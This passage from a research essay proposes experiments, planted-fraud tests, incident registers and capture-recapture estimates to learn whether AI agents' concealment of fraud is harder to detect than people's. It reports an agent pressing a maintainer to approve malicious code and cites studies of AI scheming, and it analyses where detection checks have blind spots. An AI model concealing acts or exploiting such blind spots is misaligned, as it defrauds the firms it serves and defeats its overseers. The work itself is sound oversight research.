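The 199 cases must be separate frauds, not repeated verdicts on the same few. If 20 people each invent ten frauds, and frauds by the same person are correlated at 0.1, the researchers need 1.9 times as many human cases, or about 380. Similarly, a thousand frauds by one AI model are evidence about only that model.

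Reviewers may also treat AI work differently, whatever its quality. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, gave managers identical documents with planted errors and said that an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human employee had written them. On average, they detected no effect of the label. But managers whose firms already list AI agents on their organization charts caught 7 percentage points fewer errors when the label was "AI employee" than when it was "AI tool". This result is preliminary and needs repeating, because only about 290 of the 1,261 managers surveyed (23%) worked at such firms, and they were split across three labels. In the matched experiment, researchers could label a random half of each insider's cases "human" and the rest "AI" to separate the insider's skill from the reviewers' attitudes toward AI.

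The experiment couldn't show how often AI systems conceal things when nobody has told them to. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Researchers can be certain of the labels when they assign the concealment themselves, but those examples only cover concealment on instruction.

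In *RogueAI* (2026), players questioned AI agents and tried to identify the deceptive one. They succeeded in 235 of 415 sessions, or 56.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Players who asked more questions did not clearly do better. More questioning may not help, or players who were struggling may have asked more questions. Assigning the number of questions at random would settle which explanation is right. The game also had no human deceivers, so it can't show whether AI concealment is harder to detect than human concealment.

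If reviewers still catch fewer AI cases when they have the bank's records, AI concealment is harder to detect even with good evidence. If the gap disappears when they have those records, this supports the view that existing checks will also work for AI. Proponents of that view would still have to show that real firms look at the bank's records.

### Planted cases in working organizations

Reviewers in an experiment know they are looking for fraud, so their results may not show how well a clerk with 40 invoices to process would notice it. To test detection during ordinary work, including by audits and tip lines, researchers would have to plant false suppliers in firms that agree to it. Human testers would create some of the suppliers, and an AI agent would create the rest. The researchers would record whether the firm found each one, how long that took and which check exposed it.

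The firm's board would have to consent, and staff would need to know that tests happen, though not when. Payments would go to an account that the auditors control, and nobody would face discipline for being fooled. The AI agent would need strict limits on what it could access, since an agent in a UK government test pressed a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. Forty firms that each accepted five human and five AI cases would supply 200 of each. Comparing human and AI cases within each firm would keep differences between careful and careless firms from distorting the result.

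Airports have run tests like this for years. In 2015, government auditors got weapons and fake explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, as Zenko recounts in *How Not to Red Team*. According to ABC News, one tester set off an alarm, but the screener who patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back. In 2017, screeners, their equipment or their procedures failed more than half the time, and *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) quotes a source who said a failure rate of 80% was "in the ballpark".

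These rates are weak evidence about AI, but the tests had a flaw that could also bias a comparison between humans and AI. Screeners did better when local staff ran the tests than when outside contractors did, partly because the screeners could recognize the local staff. If the human tester is a nervous newcomer whom everyone suspects, and the AI agent looks like the one the firm uses every day, AI concealment will seem harder to detect than it is.

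The results also have to be made public. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that the US government restricted a key finding from its latest airport tests to 13 people, none of them in the leadership of the agency that runs the checkpoints. Firms would have to agree in advance to publication, or only the flattering results might appear.

Simulated phishing, in which a firm sends its own staff fake scam emails, is closer to the clerk's situation. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten such campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organization over eight months and found that training had limited value. Click rates depended heavily on the story in the email. HR Dive reports that 1.8% of employees clicked on a link to update their Outlook password and 30.8% on a link about a change to the vacation policy,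 a 17-fold difference between two emails from the same researchers. If the human and AI testers used different stories, that could hide any difference in skill, so both should use the same story in some cases.

Firms also have to choose at random who receives which test. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) points out that employees often get training because they clicked on something risky, so simply comparing trained and untrained staff is misleading. A firm that gave its AI agent only the routine purchases would have the same problem.

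A test of how well a whole organization detects concealment should let employees talk to one another, because conversations between colleagues are one of the ways firms catch fraud. Phishing researchers tend to prevent such conversations, which makes sense for measuring individual clicks. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), for example, describes a year-long test, with more than 13,000 emails, that was designed to keep employees from warning one another.

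In *Paper Versus Practice*, Soltes (2020) tested tip lines by contacting nearly 250 firms with four invented concerns, including bribery and harassment. A fifth of the firms had an obstacle such as a disconnected phone line or a bouncing email address, and about 10% didn't respond in time. Because he submitted the tips himself and staged no wrongdoing, he learned whether the lines worked but not whether anyone would have used them. Planting a fake supplier would test both.

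If firms find the AI agent's suppliers as often and as quickly as the human testers' suppliers, the argument from existing checks gains its best support so far. The opposite result would favour the view that AI concealment is harder to detect, especially if tips account for the gap. But the firms that volunteer will probably be better run than most, and no board will let a planted fraud run for five years. Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a firm is safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise says that when tests of an AI model fail to find a risk, this doesn't show that the risk is low. No published study of planted cases appears to have had an AI agent conceal a fraud inside a working firm.

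### A register of real incidents

A register would list real acts of concealment by people and by AI systems, recording when each began, when it was discovered and which check exposed it. It could include long deceptions that nobody would permit as a test, but recent cases would have had less time to come to light.

Medical researchers face this problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. If they have followed a patient for three months, they record that she survived at least that long, rather than dropping her from the study or guessing when she will die. This approach is called survival analysis, and in a study of concealment, the event being timed would be discovery instead of death.

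Suppose researchers follow 100 human frauds for 12 months, and firms discover 50 of them. They follow 100 AI cases for only three months, and firms discover 16. The AI cases look three times as hard to find. But in both groups, firms discover about 5.6% of the remaining hidden cases each month:

1 − 0.944¹² = 0.50 and 1 − 0.944³ = 0.16

Survival analysis compares these monthly rates, so the shorter follow-up no longer makes AI look better at hiding.

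This works only if researchers know about the cases that are still hidden, which an ordinary register does not include. To find them, researchers could choose some AI agents and some employees at random and audit everything they did. A fraud that only this audit finds would count as having survived the firm's normal checks until that day. Researchers can treat planted cases that a firm never finds the same way.

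Current data fall well short of what such a study would need. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) combines 9,001 records of AI incidents, of which only 4,276 include the date the harm began. When only the year is known, it records the date as 1 January, which is reasonable for its own purpose but could add almost 12 months to a measured detection delay. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reports that the field has no standard way of classifying incidents, so one database may classify an incident as concealment while another classifies it as a malfunction.

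A register of incidents needs to separate deliberate concealment from failures of measurement, because incidents can go unnoticed without anyone hiding them. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that 19 of 36 public AI incidents set off no alert, and that people found them through audits, manual reviews or complaints. Counting these measurement failures as concealment would make poor monitoring look like skilled deception.

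*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) is the closest thing to a start. It draws on 183,420 transcripts of AI conversations shared on X and identifies 698 incidents related to scheming, which it defines as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold between October 2025 and March 2026, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold. But incidents "related" to scheming include open disobedience, and the collection contains only incidents where a user noticed something and posted it, so it would miss an agent that fooled its user completely.

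*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) applies epidemiologists' methods of correcting for late disease reports to AI incidents. It states that its data come from the media and so describe patterns of reporting, not true rates. This correction helps with cases that will eventually be reported, but not with those that never will be.

Economists have tried to learn about undiscovered cartels (groups of companies that secretly fix prices) from how long the discovered ones lasted. *A tip of the iceberg?* (Ormosi, 2011) describes one such study, which estimated that a US cartel had at most a 13 to 17% chance of being caught in any year, assuming that this chance stayed constant. The paper also describes a theory in which better enforcement makes the *discovered* cartels last longer, because unstable ones never form. Similarly, if firms immediately block AI agents' crude attempts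 at concealment, the cases that reach the register could be the careful, long-running ones, and longer delays before detection would then reflect better checks.

A longer delay before detection in AI cases would favour the view that AI concealment is harder to detect, but only if the firms had similar checks and the acts were of similar kinds. Equal monthly detection rates over several years would favour the view that it is not harder. A register can't produce either result soon, since the most capable agents have existed for only a few months.

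### Two searches of the same records

Suppose two teams independently search the same firms' records for concealed acts by AI agents. One team finds 40 cases, the other finds 30, and 12 of these are the same. The first team therefore found 12 of the second team's 30, or 40%. If it found 40% of all cases, its 40 cases imply a total of 100:

40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the teams found 58 different cases, which leaves about 42 of the estimated 100 hidden. Chance alone makes this estimate imprecise. A version of the formula designed for small samples gives a total of 97 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 65 to 129.

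Ecologists developed the method to count animals, by trapping and marking some and seeing how many marked ones turn up in the next trap. It assumes that being found by one search doesn't make a case more or less likely to be found by the other. Suppose there really are 100 cases. The estimate then depends on the overlap:

| How the searches relate | Cases in common | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
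| They tend to find different cases | 6 | 200 |
| They are independent | 12 | 100 |
| They tend to find the same cases | 20 | 60 |

When two teams search separately for AI concealment, the most likely source of error is that they tend to find and miss the same cases. Some cases will be easy for everyone, and if both teams use the same language model to read the logs, they will probably also miss the same things. It would help if one team started from payment records, looking for payments without deliveries, while the other started from the agents' logs. Researchers could also plant 100 known cases and count how many both teams find. If one team finds 40 and the other finds 30, about 12 should overlap by chance, and a much larger overlap would show that the teams' findings are not independent.

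The overlap between the two teams' findings cannot reveal cases that neither team is able to find. If there were another 100 perfectly hidden frauds, the teams would still find 40 and 30, with 12 in common, and the estimate would still be 100. Ormosi met this problem when he applied a related method to firms that the European Commission had caught in cartels between 1985 and 2005. He treated every firm as marked from the first time the authorities caught it, and used how often they caught marked firms again to estimate that they discover less than a fifth of cartels. He treats that as an upper limit, since firms that nobody has caught are presumably harder to catch.

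A study could compare AI systems with people by running deep forensic audits at firms and checking how many of the concealment cases they uncover the firms had already found. For each group, that share would estimate how often ordinary checks detect concealment. The collapse of Arthur Andersen made a similar estimate possible for corporate fraud. If firms had already found 40% of the human cases and 10% of the AI ones, AI concealment would be harder to detect. Equal shares would suggest that existing checks work about as well on AI systems as on people, though the audits themselves might be worse at finding AI cases. There appears to be no published estimate of this kind for AI systems.

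### Telling degree from kind

Even a large, reliable gap could be only a difference of degree. To test this, researchers would repeat the matched experiment with one, three, ten and 30 reviewers working separately on each case, and check whether the share of cases that every reviewer misses keeps falling as the number of reviewers grows.

Ten reviewers may not be enough. In the earlier example of a shared blind spot, a single reviewer caught 20% of AI cases, and 30% of the cases were impossible for any reviewer to catch. If those 30% were instead only hard to catch, each reviewer might have a 5% chance of catching any one of them, while the average catch rate across all AI cases stayed at 20%.

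| Reviewers | Missed if 30% of cases are hard | Missed if 30% of cases are in a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 21% | 32% |
| 30 | 6% | 30% |

With ten reviewers, both miss rates are well above the 11% expected if all cases were equally difficult. It takes 30 reviewers to show that larger groups keep catching more of the hard cases but none of those in the blind spot. The human cases need the same test, because if detection also plateaus when skilled humans do the concealing, the plateau reflects a weakness in the check rather than a difference between humans and AI.

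Researchers should also vary the type of check, because a difference in kind between human and AI concealment applies only to a particular check. For example, they could compare having 30 people read the paperwork with making one call to the bank.

Repeating the study with a series of stronger models, while keeping the firm, the records and the reviewers' training the same, would show how detection changes as models improve, which testing a weaker model alone could not. Suppose catching 90% of cases takes three reviewers for one model, six for the next and 12 for the one after that. The difference is still one of degree, though a firm might soon be unable to afford enough reviewers. If no number of reviewers reaches 90% for the newest model, an assumption that held for the previous model has failed, and researchers could compare the two models' cases to find out which assumption it was.

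| Pattern of results | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Reviewers catch AI and human cases equally often at every stage, and so do firms with planted cases | AI concealment is no harder to detect with these checks |
| Reviewers catch fewer AI cases from the explanation alone, but equally many with outside records | AI is harder to judge by its words, and existing checks work where firms use outside records |
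| Reviewers catch equally many in the experiment, but firms miss more of the planted AI cases | Firms check AI agents less carefully or give them more control over records |
| Reviewers miss more AI cases, but the misses keep falling as reviewers are added | The difference is one of degree |
| Misses level off for AI cases but keep falling for skilled humans | The difference is one of kind for that check |
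| Misses level off for both | The check has a blind spot, which AI systems and people can both exploit |
| Each stronger model takes more reviewers, but enough reviewers still catch it | The difference is one of degree and is growing |
| The register shows short delays for AI cases, but two searches suggest that most cases remain hidden | The short delays reflect only the cases that were easy to find |
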